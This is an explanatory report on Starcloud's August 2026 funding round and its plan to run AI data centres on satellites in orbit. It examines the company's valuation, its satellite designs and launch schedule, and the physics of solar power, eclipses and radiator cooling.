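# Starcloud's $250 million raise and its plan for AI data centres in orbit

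## What an orbital data centre is and what Starcloud plans to build

On 21 August 2026 Starcloud, a startup in Redmond, Washington, announced that it had raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion to build data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) on satellites. It eventually aims to have a fleet of 88,000 satellites with a combined 20 gigawatts of computing, according to Via Satellite's *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation* (2026). At the time of the announcement, it had launched one satellite, a 60-kilogram test craft.

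A data centre is a building full of computers, with the equipment that powers, cools and connects them. AI data centres mainly use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Developers use GPUs to train models, which means setting a model's internal numbers from data. A large training run can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks, and the chips must sit close together because they constantly exchange results. Developers also use GPUs for inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests, such as a question typed into a chatbot. Each request needs far fewer chips and is independent of the others, so operators can spread inference over many separate machines. This difference between training and inference is the main reason Starcloud's plans changed a good deal between 2024 and 2026.

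The industry measures the size of a computing system by the electrical power it draws. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, a megawatt a million and a gigawatt a billion. *Why we should train AI in space* (Feilden, Oltean and Johnston, 2024), the white paper in which Starcloud's founders set out their original idea, puts one rack of Nvidia's newest AI servers at the time at 120 kilowatts and large data centres at about 100 megawatts, with some planned ones approaching a gigawatt. The largest campuses under construction in 2026 will draw as much power as several million homes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit* (2026).

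### Power on the ground and sunlight in orbit

The International Energy Agency projects that data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, more than double the earlier level, according to another startup in Starcloud's business cited in *Orbital raises USD $5 million for AI compute satellites* (Tarre, 2026). That is an average draw of about 108 gigawatts.

Starcloud complains most often about the wait for new power. In McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*, an interview from May 2026, chief executive Philip Johnston said that the biggest constraint is building new energy infrastructure fast enough, and that in some regions even a fairly simple solar farm can wait years for permits. A large data centre has to queue for a grid connection, and it may need new power lines or a new power station, each with its own reviews. MCJ's *AI Hits a Power Wall. Starcloud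 Launches Data Centers Into Orbit*, the notes to an investment firm's podcast, gives a lead time of five to ten years for new power projects. Feilden and colleagues cited xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which ran gas generators at its Memphis cluster because the grid could not yet supply enough power.

Most of these claims come from people with a stake in the alternative, but some other evidence supports them. The Next Web's *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book* (2026) reports that 63% of Europe's new data centre capacity is going outside the five established hubs because of grid queues and land. Payload's *Starcloud Announces $250M Series A Extension* cites a spring 2026 Gallup poll in which about 71% of Americans opposed a data centre near them. The European figure also shows that when a hub is full, developers build elsewhere on the ground.

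Sunlight in orbit is not blocked by clouds or air, and in the right orbit there is no night. A solar array's capacity factor is its average output as a share of its maximum. Feilden and colleagues give a median of 24% for American solar farms and expect more than 95% for their array in orbit, where peak output is also about 40% higher. Together, these differences mean the same array would produce about five and a half times as much energy a year in orbit (95 ÷ 24 × 1.4). Johnston told McKinsey the figure was eight times, which would fit a comparison with a cloudier site with a capacity factor of about 17%.

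Most orbits would waste part of this advantage. Starcloud plans to fly in low Earth orbit, which extends up to about 2,000 kilometres above the ground and contains most satellites. A satellite there circles the planet in roughly one and a half to two hours and usually passes through Earth's shadow on each orbit, so it needs batteries. A dawn-dusk orbit avoids nearly all of the shadow. It passes almost over the poles and follows the line between day and night. The plane of the orbit turns once a year, which keeps it aligned with that line as Earth goes round the Sun. Feilden and colleagues chose this orbit because near-constant light almost doubles the average power compared with orbits that have a day and a night, and lets the computers run continuously without much battery storage.

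Orbit also has drawbacks. A vacuum carries no heat away, so a satellite can cool its chips only with radiators, panels that emit heat as infrared light. Radiation damages electronics, nobody comes to make repairs, and every kilogram has to go up on a rocket. Johnston told McKinsey that computing in space generally costs more than computing on the ground today, largely because of launch costs.

An orbital data centre is one or more satellites carrying server-class processors that run computing jobs in space. A constellation is a group of many satellites that an operator runs as one system. In SpaceNews' *Starcloud achieves unicorn status with $170 million raise for orbital data centers*, Johnston listed the parts of the company's main design as "solar panels, radiators, chips and two optical terminals"; the terminals are laser links to other satellites. Johnston admitted to McKinsey that calling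 the first satellite a data centre was "a stretch", and thought the name would fit only with the third design.

### The company and its three satellites

Johnston traces the idea to a weekend trip to Texas around 2023 to see where SpaceX was building Starship, its very large reusable rocket. He had worked on satellite projects for national space agencies at the consultancy McKinsey, and he began to ask what much cheaper launches would make possible. He put the question to an old friend, Ezra Feilden, an engineer who had spent a decade working on satellites and specialised in solar arrays and other large structures that unfold in space. They first considered solar power stations that would beam electricity to Earth, but dropped the idea because most of the energy would be lost in transmission. Putting the computers beside the solar panels avoids that loss because only data has to travel down.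 The third founder, Adi Oltean, had been a software engineer on SpaceX's Starlink broadband satellites after two decades at Microsoft, where he worked on large GPU clusters.

Starcloud began in 2024 as Lumen Orbit and changed its name in 2025. Early on it went through Y Combinator, an accelerator that gives young companies money and advice in return for shares. Its launch notice, Y Combinator's *Starcloud🚀 Data Centers in Space*, proposed to train future large AI models in orbit. It gave May 2025 for the first launch and the second half of 2026 for the next, with a larger satellite every year until the company reached gigawatt scale. According to Wikipedia, Starcloud-1 launched on 2 November 2025, about six months late. It carried an Nvidia H100, a GPU of the type used in data centres on the ground, and the company used it to run one language model and train another, very small one.

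The table sets that satellite beside the two designs meant to follow it. The masses are those that SpaceNews reported in March 2026.

| | Mass | Power | Rocket | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 | 60 kg | About 1 kW, or about 80 W (accounts conflict) | Falcon 9, shared flight | Launched November 2025 |
| Starcloud-2 | About 450 kg | 8 kW | Falcon 9, shared flight | Two booked for 2027 |
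| Starcloud-3 | About 3 tonnes | 200 kW | Starship | In development; 2028 at the earliest |

Johnston's own power figures for Starcloud-1 conflict. He told McKinsey it was a roughly one-kilowatt satellite, but he told SpaceNews that Starcloud-2's 8 kilowatts would be around 100 times as much, which implies about 80 watts for Starcloud-1. He may have meant peak power in one interview and average power in the other, but he doesn't explain the difference in either. He also gave McKinsey a rounder figure of 10 kilowatts for Starcloud-2.

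Starcloud-3's planned power of 200 kilowatts is 25 times that of Starcloud-2, with less than seven times the mass. That works out to about 67 watts per kilogram, up from 18, so the company has to cut the mass of the whole craft per watt by almost three quarters. Even so, 200 kilowatts is less than two of the server racks in the founders' white paper would use. SiliconANGLE describes the figure as covering the cooling equipment as well as the graphics cards, so the chips would get somewhat less.

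The planned launch date for Starcloud-2 has moved. An older version of Starcloud's web page said the satellite would be fully operational in orbit by 2026, and in March of that year the website Parameter gave October 2026 for the launch. In a spring interview, published in late May in *Starcloud’s path to 88,000 computing satellites* (Foust, 2026), Johnston said the launch would be "in eight months". In the McKinsey interview, also from May, he said "about a year". By August, The Next Web reported, the company had booked two Starcloud-2 satellites on rideshares in 2027, which are rocket flights on which several customers' satellites share the space and the price. Starcloud does not appear to have published a more exact date since. In *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*, Boyle (2026) reported on 30 September that a spacecraft built by Firefly will take a different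 machine, a prototype Starcloud data centre, to the Moon in 2028.

Johnston's expected date for Starcloud-3 has also slipped. In March he told SpaceNews that it could begin flying in mid to late 2028. He reasoned that Starship would start carrying SpaceX's own new Starlink satellites by early 2027 and would take other companies' cargo 18 to 24 months later. In the interview with Foust he gave roughly the same starting point and the same interval, but concluded that the flights would probably come in 2029 or 2030. Unlike the earlier dates, the later ones allow for some delay to Starship.

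### From one structure to 88,000 satellites

In 2024 the founders had in mind a single 5-gigawatt data centre. Feilden and colleagues described a solar array about 4 kilometres long and 4 kilometres wide. Rockets would bring up containers of servers, each weighing up to about 100 tonnes and drawing about 40 megawatts. The containers would dock with a central spine that supplied power, cooling and network connections. Operators could replace old containers one at a time, while the cooling and power systems would last about 15 years.

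The founders based the size on training the largest AI models, which they expected to need clusters of several gigawatts from 2027, too large for existing energy infrastructure on the ground. The chips in a training run have to exchange results with very little delay, so the founders assumed that all the containers would sit within a few hundred metres of each other, which ruled out scattering the work over separate satellites.

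In February 2026 Starcloud applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio links of US commercial satellites, for a constellation of up to 88,000 satellites. It still had no approval in August. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reported that SpaceX received the first US authorisation for an orbital data centre constellation in November. Johnston explained on Bloomberg television why Starcloud had moved from a giant array to separate satellites. He said the drawings of the array dated from a time when most AI work was training, and the founders had wanted to show that they could handle the hardest case. He now expected inference to make up 99% of AI work very soon. A satellite can answer requests by itself, so Starcloud no longer has to assemble a large structure in orbit by docking.

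Johnston offered no evidence for the 99%, and the forecast is convenient for a company that has just given up on training for now. But the case for separate satellites does not depend on so high a figure. If inference is a very large market, a company can start serving it with one satellite, without first learning to assemble a structure several kilometres across. A failure also does less harm, because the operator can send the work to another satellite.

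Starcloud's smaller satellites lack some of the advantages of the 2024 design. Feilden and colleagues had argued for very large containers partly because the mass of radiation shielding grows with a container's surface while computing grows with its volume, so a bigger one needs less shielding per chip. A three-tonne satellite gets less of this benefit than a 100-tonne container. It also has no replaceable parts. Starcloud expects each satellite to work for about five years and then burn up in the atmosphere, along with its panels and radiators.

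The giant structure remains a distant ambition. SiliconANGLE reports plans for a Starcloud-4 with container-shaped modules and a "2.5-square-mile" solar array. That figure is probably a misreading of the old design, in which the array measured 2.5 miles (4 kilometres) on each side. Starcloud still talks on its home page about putting the largest training clusters in space, but Johnston told Foust that the company would not be training models there "anytime soon".

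The new target of 20 gigawatts from 88,000 satellites works out to about 227 kilowatts each, so the constellation would consist of Starcloud-3s or something slightly more powerful. At exactly 200 kilowatts each, the total would be 17.6 gigawatts, but Johnston uses words like "about" for both numbers, so the gap is probably rounding. Running continuously at 20 gigawatts, the constellation would use about 175 terawatt-hours a year, nearly a fifth of the projected use of all the world's data centres in 2030.

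Because each satellite would last five years, Starcloud would have to replace 17,600 a year, or about 340 a week, to keep its target of 88,000 in orbit. According to The Next Web, Johnston intends to raise production to 100 a week. At that rate the fleet would stop growing at 26,000 satellites and a little over 5 gigawatts, because old satellites would be burning up as fast as new ones arrived. SpaceNews reports a long-term vision of launching hundreds of satellites a month to add tens of gigawatts a year, but even 10 gigawatts a year would take more than 4,000 Starcloud-3s a month. To meet these goals, Starcloud would have to build satellites several times faster than any rate Johnston has described, or make later ones that last longer or carry much more power.

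Starcloud has so far booked launches for only two Starcloud-2 satellites, at 8 kilowatts each. Their combined 16 kilowatts is less than a seventh of one 120-kilowatt server rack, and would have to grow 1.25 million times to reach the company's 20-gigawatt target.

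## The August 2026 financing: investors, price and use of the money

Starcloud depends largely on investors until Starship can carry its Starcloud-3 satellites. The $250 million it announced in August is the most it has raised at one time.

Starcloud called the August deal an extension of its Series A from March. A Series A is usually a startup's first large sale of shares, and pays for turning a prototype into a business. It follows the smaller pre-seed and seed rounds, which pay for a team and the prototype. In an extension, a company sells more shares under the name of a round it has already announced, often at the same price. Starcloud's new shares cost almost twice as much, so the deal was closer to a new round. It was also the second extension. According to Payload's *Starcloud Raises $170M Series A at $1.1B Valuation*, the venture capital firm Benchmark led the first part of the March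 round, then Benchmark and EQT together led an extension.

### The investors

Manhattan West, an investment firm, led the August round. StorageNewsletter's *Starcloud Raises $250 Million at $2.3 Billion Valuation to Scale AI* (2026), an edited copy of Starcloud's press release, lists Nvidia, Cisco Investments, Cedar Capital, Goanna Capital and Standard Capital as new investors. Earlier investors Benchmark, EQT, Soma, NFX and 776 also took part.

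Manhattan West had also invested in March, and Payload lists SpaceX among its other investments. The lead investor in a round usually negotiates the price. A lead investor that already owns shares makes a paper gain on them when the price rises, so the August valuation is slightly weaker evidence of Starcloud's worth than a price negotiated by a newcomer. But Manhattan West and the five new investors were also buying at that price.

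Lauren Selig of Manhattan West became a board observer, a role that normally lets her attend meetings but not vote. Benchmark had received a full board seat in March, filled by its partner Chetan Puttagunta.

Several shareholders have business reasons to want data centres in orbit. Nvidia sells GPUs, and Cisco sells networking equipment. Monolithic Power Systems, which invested in March, makes chips that manage electrical power. EQT's assets include more than 70 data centres on the ground, according to SpaceNews.

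### What the valuation means

The $2.3 billion valuation is post-money, so it includes the $250 million just invested. The investors valued the company at $2.05 billion before the investment. Their new shares make up about 10.9% of the company (250 ÷ 2,300).

The March valuation of $1.1 billion was also post-money, so the company was valued at $930 million before the investment, and the $170 million bought about 15.5% of it. Starcloud raised more money in August but sold a smaller share of the company. The two rounds together sold about a quarter of the company, unless it also issued other shares.

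Starcloud's valuation more than doubled, from $1.1 billion in March to $2.3 billion, but the second figure includes the $250 million of new cash. Without that cash the valuation was $2.05 billion, a gain of about 86% for someone who bought shares in March. Access IPOs' *Starcloud Stock* reproduces share prices from the data provider Caplight that show a similar rise of 79%, from $29.99 in March to $53.74 for the extension. The $53.74 price is for the deal as the press described it in April, when the expected valuation was slightly lower.

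The $2.3 billion valuation applies the price of the newest 10.9% of Starcloud's shares to all of them. Investors in such rounds usually receive preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before founders and employees are paid if the company is sold at a low price. This makes a preferred share worth more than an ordinary one, so the valuation probably overstates what all the shares together would sell for. Starcloud hasn't published the rights attached to the August shares.

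### How the total reaches $450 million

Starcloud says it has raised $450 million since 2024. Its two 2026 rounds account for $420 million of that, which leaves about $30 million from earlier rounds. GeekWire reported the pre-seed and seed rounds in 2024 and cited TechCrunch for the $40 million valuation. More than 200 venture capitalists had contacted the company by then.

| Announced | Round | Raised | Valuation |
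|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Pre-seed | $2.4 million | Not disclosed |
| December 2024 | Seed | $11 million | $40 million |
| February 2025 | Addition to the seed round | $10 million | Not disclosed |
| March 2026 | Series A | $170 million | $1.1 billion |
| August 2026 | Series A extension | $250 million | $2.3 billion |

The $10 million came through a simplified agreement for future equity (SAFE), in which investors pay upfront and receive shares in a later round.

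The first three amounts come to $23.4 million, but Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that Starcloud raised about $34 million before the Series A. Access IPOs also lists a "strategic" round in August 2025, without an amount, which may account for the difference of about $10 million. With Sacra's estimate, the total is $454 million, close to the company's round number. The estimate also fits the total of more than $200 million that Via Satellite's *Starcloud Raises $170M to Fund Orbital Data Center Plans* (2026) gave in March.

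In early 2025 Johnston told GeekWire that the seed money would fund the company "through at least the next two launches". Only one of those launches has happened, and Starcloud has since raised about 20 times the seed amount. Most of the new money is therefore probably for Starcloud-3 and the factory that will build it.

### What the money is for

The press release lists three uses for the money: more manufacturing capacity, engineering work with Nvidia, and future launch capacity. Only the work with Nvidia, which is developing a computing module for use in space, was new in August. SiliconANGLE's *Space data center startup Starcloud raises $170M at $1.1B valuation* (2026) reported that the money raised in March would go towards a factory, rocket bookings and hiring.

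Starcloud hasn't said how it will divide the money among a factory, an engineering team and launches, which carry different risks. The company controls the first two, but money for launches is useful only if a rocket is available. Johnston told TechCrunch that securing launch capacity was now one of the biggest costs, but The Next Web found no price for a launch contract and no sign of any contract beyond the two satellites booked for 2027.

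The company hasn't disclosed its revenue either. Starcloud-2 will carry hosted payloads, equipment that other organisations pay to have on board, and Johnston told SpaceNews in March that these payments covered the whole cost of developing the satellite. Y Combinator (2026), in its directory of startups, expects Starcloud-2 to bring in more cash than it costs to build and launch, and says it will fly in the first quarter of 2027. Neither source gives an amount. A surplus on one satellite wouldn't make the company profitable, because Starcloud also has to pay for the factory and several years of work on Starcloud-3.

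If the $420 million Starcloud raised in 2026 had to last from April of that year until the end of 2029, the company could spend a little over $9 million a month, plus whatever it earned. That would easily cover salaries for the 25 employees The Next Web reported in August, but the money also has to pay for production lines, chips, launches and possibly more staff. Johnston told Payload in March that he might have 50 employees by the end of the year.

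The $250 million is very little by the standards of the data centre industry. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). At that rate, they spend $250 million about every three hours.

### Why the price nearly doubled in five months

Starcloud announced the two rounds on 30 March and 21 August, and launched no satellite in between. Most of the increase in valuation seems to have come within a month of the first round. On 30 April, The Information's *Starcloud in Talks for $2.2 Billion Valuation as SpaceX Stirs Interest* reported, citing a person involved in the deal, that the company was seeking at least $200 million at a post-money valuation of about $2.2 billion. At the start of May, SpaceNews's *Starcloud seeks more orbital data center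 funding shortly after unicorn status* reported that a source had confirmed this.

Those terms valued the company at about $2 billion before the new money, slightly less than the final $2.05 billion. Between the end of April and August, Starcloud raised the size of the deal by a quarter, but the price hardly changed. New technical results are therefore unlikely to explain much of the rise from the March price. Companies often agree a price weeks before they announce it, so more than a month may have passed between the March agreement and the April talks.

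One likely reason is that the March price was too low for the demand. Johnston told Payload at the time that Starcloud could easily have raised three times as much at that price. He argued that investors who wanted a share in orbital data centres had almost no other options, because they couldn't invest separately in Google's or Amazon's efforts and Starcloud was far ahead of other startups. As chief executive, he has an interest in saying this, but the August round supports his claim about demand.

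SpaceX probably added to investor demand. On 21 March Elon Musk outlined a SpaceX satellite with 100 kilowatts for AI processors, and he made orbital data centres an important part of the case for SpaceX's flotation, its first sale of shares to the public. Johnston said at an event on 30 April that investor demand was strong "especially since Elon has been so vocal about the possibilities." SpaceX floated in June, and Jayaprakash wrote in the Reuters report *Orbital data center startup Starcloud valued at US$2.3 billion in latest funding* that the flotation had rekindled investors' interest in space companies. The talks at $2.2 billion came before the flotation, so its success can't have affected Starcloud's price, though the expectation of it may have. The success may have helped Starcloud raise $250 million instead of $200 million.

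SpaceX's interest in orbital data centres makes them look more credible to investors, but it also gives Starcloud a very large competitor. After June, investors who wanted a stake in them could also buy SpaceX shares, although most of SpaceX's business is in other areas.

The Information noted that many in the data centre industry were sceptical, and The Next Web reported that Masayoshi Son, the head of the technology investor SoftBank, dismissed the idea in June. The August investors could have accepted the high valuation without thinking success likely, because venture investors expect most of their companies to fail and a few to make up for the rest. For example, if Starcloud would be worth a hypothetical $100 billion if its plan worked and nothing otherwise, investing at a $2.3 billion valuation would break even at a 2.3% chance of success. If later rounds halved the investors' share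 of the company, the chance would have to be 4.6%.

### Nvidia as supplier and shareholder

Before it bought shares in Starcloud, Nvidia supplied chips for the company's first satellite at a discount through Inception, its programme for startups. Johnston told TechCrunch that Nvidia invested when it did because of the data from Starcloud-1, and that it reviewed the technology more thoroughly than any of the venture capital firms did.

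This is plausible because Nvidia knows how its H100 behaves on the ground and could compare that with the records from orbit, which most venture investors would struggle to do. But the account comes only from Johnston. Starcloud's announcement contains no statement from Nvidia, and nobody has published the review. Nvidia also invests very widely. Technopolis News' *Participações da Nvidia em startups chegam a US$ 65,5 bilhões* (2026) counts nearly 350 startups in almost three years, or about ten a month, so an Nvidia investment is only modest evidence that a startup's technology works.

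The size of the investment is uncertain too. One unnamed person told TechCrunch that Nvidia put in $25 million, but neither company has confirmed it, according to The Next Web. If the figure is right, Nvidia provided a tenth of the round and owns about 1.1% of Starcloud. The investment would also be very small by Nvidia's standards. Osmonbekov (2026) reported that Nvidia put $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in nine months, more than 2,000 times as much.

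Critics call many of Nvidia's investments circular. If Nvidia buys $2 billion of shares in a company that rents out computing power, and the company spends the money on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia records $2 billion of sales before any outside customer has paid for computing. Demand for the chips then looks stronger than it is, and if the AI boom ends, Nvidia loses sales and the value of its shares in the company. The Next Web's *Nvidia now holds $99bn in shares* cites the investor Michael Burry, who thinks Nvidia is overreaching. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replies in Gizmodo's *Nvidia Tries to Defend Against Circular Dealmaking Accusations* that the returns will be excellent and the risk is limited, partly because other customers could use the same equipment if one failed.

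This objection applies only weakly to Starcloud at present. The two satellites it has booked will draw a total of 16 kilowatts, enough for very few chips, so Starcloud could return only a small part of $25 million to Nvidia by equipping them. The objection would carry more weight if Starcloud began building hundreds of Starcloud-3s.

For now, the more relevant worry is Nvidia's influence. Other investors may treat its investment as an independent endorsement of the technology, even though Nvidia would profit from a new market for its chips. Starcloud may also find it harder to choose a competitor's processor. The Next Web cites Ian Fogg, an analyst at CCS Insight, as saying that Nvidia's investments in general help companies innovate but give Nvidia some say in whether the results suit it.

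In return, Nvidia can expect engineering data. Starcloud's satellites are to be an early flight platform for Nvidia's space module, and what Starcloud learned from running the H100 in orbit is already influencing the module's design, according to Payload. Such test results could be worth $25 million to Nvidia even if Starcloud never makes a profit.

Nvidia doesn't need Starcloud in particular to succeed. Three days after the round, Nvidia (2026) announced that SpaceX would use a version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system in the first satellite of its own orbital data centre design, Starmind. Nvidia also held about $21 billion of SpaceX shares at the end of June, about 840 times its reported investment in Starcloud.

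## Electricity from sunlight and the removal of heat

In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Greetings, Earthlings*, Johnston estimated that Starcloud spends about 70% of its engineering time on cooling and the other 30% on making the chips reliable in orbit. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a satellite that draws 200 kilowatts must shed about 200 kilowatts of heat for as long as it runs. Only a tiny share of the energy leaves as laser light carrying data.

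A smaller computer that draws the same power needs the same area of solar panel and radiator. Nvidia announced an orbital system with 72 GPUs on 1 December, and GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) reports that the target is a third of the mass and volume of the equivalent rack on the ground.

### From sunlight to electricity

Above the atmosphere, each square metre that faces the Sun receives about 1,361 watts of sunlight. The electrical power of a solar array is:

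P = S × A × efficiency

P is the power in watts, S is the 1,361 watts per square metre, A is the area of the array in square metres, and the efficiency is the share of the sunlight that becomes usable electricity. S is a yearly average. Earth's orbit is slightly oval, so the true value is about 3% higher in January and 3% lower in July.

Feilden and colleagues assumed silicon cells that convert 22% of the light and fill 90% of the array, for an overall efficiency of 19.8%, or about 270 watts per square metre. Arrays in use do worse. Forethought, a research group that works on the effects of advanced AI, reports in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) that the array of SpaceX's Starlink V3 satellite produces 50.4 kilowatts from 257 square metres. That is 196 watts per square metre, or an efficiency of 14.4%. Wiring, heat, the control electronics and gaps between the cells account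 for most of the difference.

| Power | Area at 19.8% (white paper) | Area at 14.4% (Starlink V3) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kW (Starcloud-2) | 30 m² | 41 m² |
| 200 kW (Starcloud-3) | 740 m² | 1,020 m² |
| 20 GW (all 88,000 satellites) | 74 km² | 102 km² |

A tennis court covers about 260 square metres, so a Starcloud-3 would need roughly three or four courts of solar panel. Johnston told McKinsey it might need "several tennis courts", which fits both figures. Scientific American's *The largest-ever satellite of its kind just unfurled its wings* describes BlueBird 6, whose 223-square-metre antenna was the largest that any company had unfolded on a communications satellite in low Earth orbit. The International Space Station (ISS) has much larger solar arrays than a Starcloud-3 would, but several shuttle flights carried them up in sections and astronauts helped to install them. A Starcloud-3 would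 travel in a slot in Starship's side and then have to unfold its array by itself.

The same formula can be used to check the company's original design, a square array 4 kilometres on each side that was meant to yield 5 gigawatts. The array would receive 21.8 gigawatts of sunlight, so it would have to convert 23% of that to electricity. With the white paper's cells and spacing, the formula gives 4.3 gigawatts. Reaching 5 would require sides of about 4.3 kilometres, though the founders called their dimensions approximate. The calculation leaves out ageing, losses in the wiring and the power for the cooling pumps. At the efficiency of the Starlink V3 array, the 4-kilometre square would produce only 3.1 gigawatts.

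Electronics between the array and the chips have to lower the voltage, since the core of a modern processor runs at about one volt. Feilden and colleagues propose high-voltage lines for the long run from the panels. Carrying 200 kilowatts takes 2,000 amps at 100 volts and 250 amps at 800 volts. The heat lost in a given wire grows with the square of the current, so the higher voltage cuts the loss by a factor of 64, or allows much thinner and lighter wires. But it also requires better insulation and heavier converters near the chips.

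### Eclipses, batteries and ageing cells

*Space-Based Data Centers* (Elbert, Werlé and colleagues, 2026), a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) study, estimates that satellites in ordinary low orbits spend about a third of their time in Earth's shadow. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), written for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the share at about 40%, which lowers the average sunlight to around 800 watts per square metre. Starcloud's dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of that shadow, so its satellites do not need large batteries or extra panels to recharge them.

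The founders claim that a panel in this orbit yields over five times as much energy as one on the ground. Forethought's estimate is lower, at three to five times the yield of a good site on the ground. The saving in batteries may matter as much. In Forethought's model, a solar-powered data centre on the ground with no grid connection and no gas needs 4.6 kilowatts of panels and 80 kilowatt-hours of batteries for every kilowatt it uses continuously. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit needs 1.6 kilowatts of panels, including a reserve for ageing, and almost no batteries. Orbit's advantage is smaller if the operator on the ground can burn gas in bad weather, because 3.5 kilowatts of panels and 12 hours of storage are then enough.

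Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the satellites would be "never in Earth's eclipse". That isn't quite right. Starcloud's *Orbital Debris Assessment Report*, part of the company's application to the FCC, mentions "rare eclipses", and Nishball and colleagues put the time in eclipse at up to 35 minutes a day for this kind of orbit.

The eclipses happen in a season around one of the solstices. Earth's axis is tilted, so the Sun moves north and south of the equator over the year, and near that solstice it shines on the orbit at enough of an angle for Earth to block the light along part of it. The season would last about ten weeks at 850 kilometres, the highest altitude in Starcloud's filing, and longer in lower orbits. At the season's peak, a satellite at 850 kilometres would spend about 16 minutes of each 102-minute orbit in shadow. Its time in shadow would average a little more than half an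 hour a day over the whole year, close to the figure from Nishball and colleagues.

Starcloud plans to let the computers stop during eclipses. According to the filing, most of the electricity will go from the arrays through voltage regulators straight to the computers, and the small batteries will supply only the low-power systems that control the satellite. The computers would be off for a little over 2% of the year, which is consistent with the founders' claim of more than 95% availability. On the worst days, they would be off for about 16% of the day. Every satellite in the same kind of orbit would have its eclipses in the same weeks, so the constellation could make up the loss by moving work between satellites only if it kept some capacity spare.

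Leaving out the batteries is a reasonable choice. Running 200 kilowatts for 16 minutes takes 53 kilowatt-hours. At roughly 200 watt-hours per kilogram, typical of good lithium-ion batteries, the batteries would weigh about 270 kilograms, or 9% of a three-tonne satellite, and would sit idle for most of the year.

The tilt that causes the eclipses also reduces the sunlight falling on any panel that can't turn to follow the Sun. If Starcloud held the array flat in the plane of the orbit, sunlight would strike it up to 32 degrees off the perpendicular at the same solstice, and output would drop by about 15%.

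Radiation and ultraviolet light wear out solar cells, and estimates of how fast differ widely. Feilden and colleagues cite a loss of 0.15% a year. Forethought reports 0.18% a year for the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3, which uses expensive cells designed for space. For cheap silicon cells like those on Starlink, Forethought assumes 8% a year, based partly on small satellites whose lightly protected cells lost 10–15% in their first six months. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that panels lose "a few percent per year".

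The choice makes a large difference to the size of the array. A panel that loses 8% of its output each year has 66% left after five years, so a satellite that still needs 200 kilowatts at the end has to start with 303. The white paper's 740 square metres would become about 1,130, or about 860 if the loss were 3% a year. Feilden and colleagues hoped to combine low cost with slow ageing by using silicon cells less than 25 micrometres thick, which recover from radiation damage when they are moderately warm. Starcloud can also accept some decline, because some of the chips will fail over the five years and the satellite will then need less power.

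### How a satellite loses heat

On the ground, a data centre loses heat by contact. Its chips warm air or water, which carries the heat away and eventually passes it to the outside air. A satellite has no surrounding air or water to take up its heat. Johnston compared the vacuum of space to the one in a thermos flask, which keeps coffee hot. The low temperature of deep space, about −270°C, helps only because very little heat radiates back from it.

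In Starcloud's design, metal heat sinks on the GPUs pass heat to a liquid coolant. Pumps move the coolant to the radiator panels, where it releases the heat before returning. In the white paper's example, the coolant enters the radiator at 35°C and leaves at 5°C. If it holds as much heat per litre as water, a 200-kilowatt satellite has to circulate about 1.6 litres a second.

The solar array doesn't need such plumbing. It absorbs more heat than the chips produce, because most of the sunlight that strikes it doesn't become electricity, but that heat is already spread over a large surface. Feilden and colleagues expect the right coating on the back of the array to be enough to cool it.

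All objects emit radiation, and at the temperature of a radiator nearly all of it is infrared. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the power emitted in watts. ε is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 for how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect black one. σ is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. A is the area of the emitting surface in square metres, and T is its temperature in kelvin (Celsius plus 273.15). A flat panel in space emits from both faces, so A is twice the area of one face.

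A perfectly black panel at 20°C (293 kelvin) emits about 419 watts per square metre from each face, or 838 from both. Feilden and colleagues assume a radiator coated in white paint with an emissivity of 0.92, which lowers the emission to 770 watts. One face is in sunlight, and the paint absorbs 9% of that light, or 123 watts. They subtract this and another 14 watts for sunlight reflected from Earth and for Earth's own heat, which leaves 633 watts per square metre of panel. Forethought uses the same equation and gets the same result.

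The 14 watts is too low. White paint reflects most sunlight, but it absorbs infrared as readily as it emits it, and Earth's heat arrives as infrared. The equation uses an absorption figure of 9% for both sunlight and Earth's heat, when the figure for Earth's heat should be 92%. It also includes the heat emitted from both faces of the panel but the heat received from Earth on only one. Correcting both mistakes raises Earth's contribution to about 126 watts and lowers the net figure to 522 watts per square metre, so the radiator has to be about a fifth larger. Earth fills less of the view in higher orbits, and at 850 kilometres the net figure rises to about 540.

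The 123 watts of direct sunlight depends on which way the panel faces. A radiator turned edge-on to the Sun would avoid nearly all of it and get rid of about 645 watts per square metre in the lower orbit. But it would then stand at an angle to the solar panels, whose infrared would warm it.

### The size of Starcloud-3's radiator

Published figures for how much heat a square metre of radiator can remove differ by almost a factor of four. The table applies them to a 200-kilowatt Starcloud-3.

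| Assumption | Heat removed per m² | Area for 200 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect black panel at 20°C, absorbing nothing (white paper) | 838 W | 240 m² |
| White panel at 20°C, less absorbed heat (white paper and Forethought) | 633 W | 316 m² |
| The same panel with Earth's heat corrected | 522 W | 383 m² |
| Elbert and colleagues | 250 W | 800 m² |
| ISS radiators, from figures in Nishball and colleagues | 215 W | 930 m² |

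Elbert and colleagues wrote that a 100-kilowatt satellite needs roughly 400 square metres, which at the same ratio gives 800 for Starcloud-3. That is more than three times the 240 square metres from the white paper's simplest figure. Accounting for real paint, sunlight and Earth's heat closes part of the gap by raising the 240 to 383.

The remaining factor of two could come from how BCG counted panel area. Elbert and colleagues don't say whether their 400 square metres is the area of the panels or the combined area of both faces. If they meant both faces, each square metre of panel would remove 500 watts, almost exactly the corrected figure.

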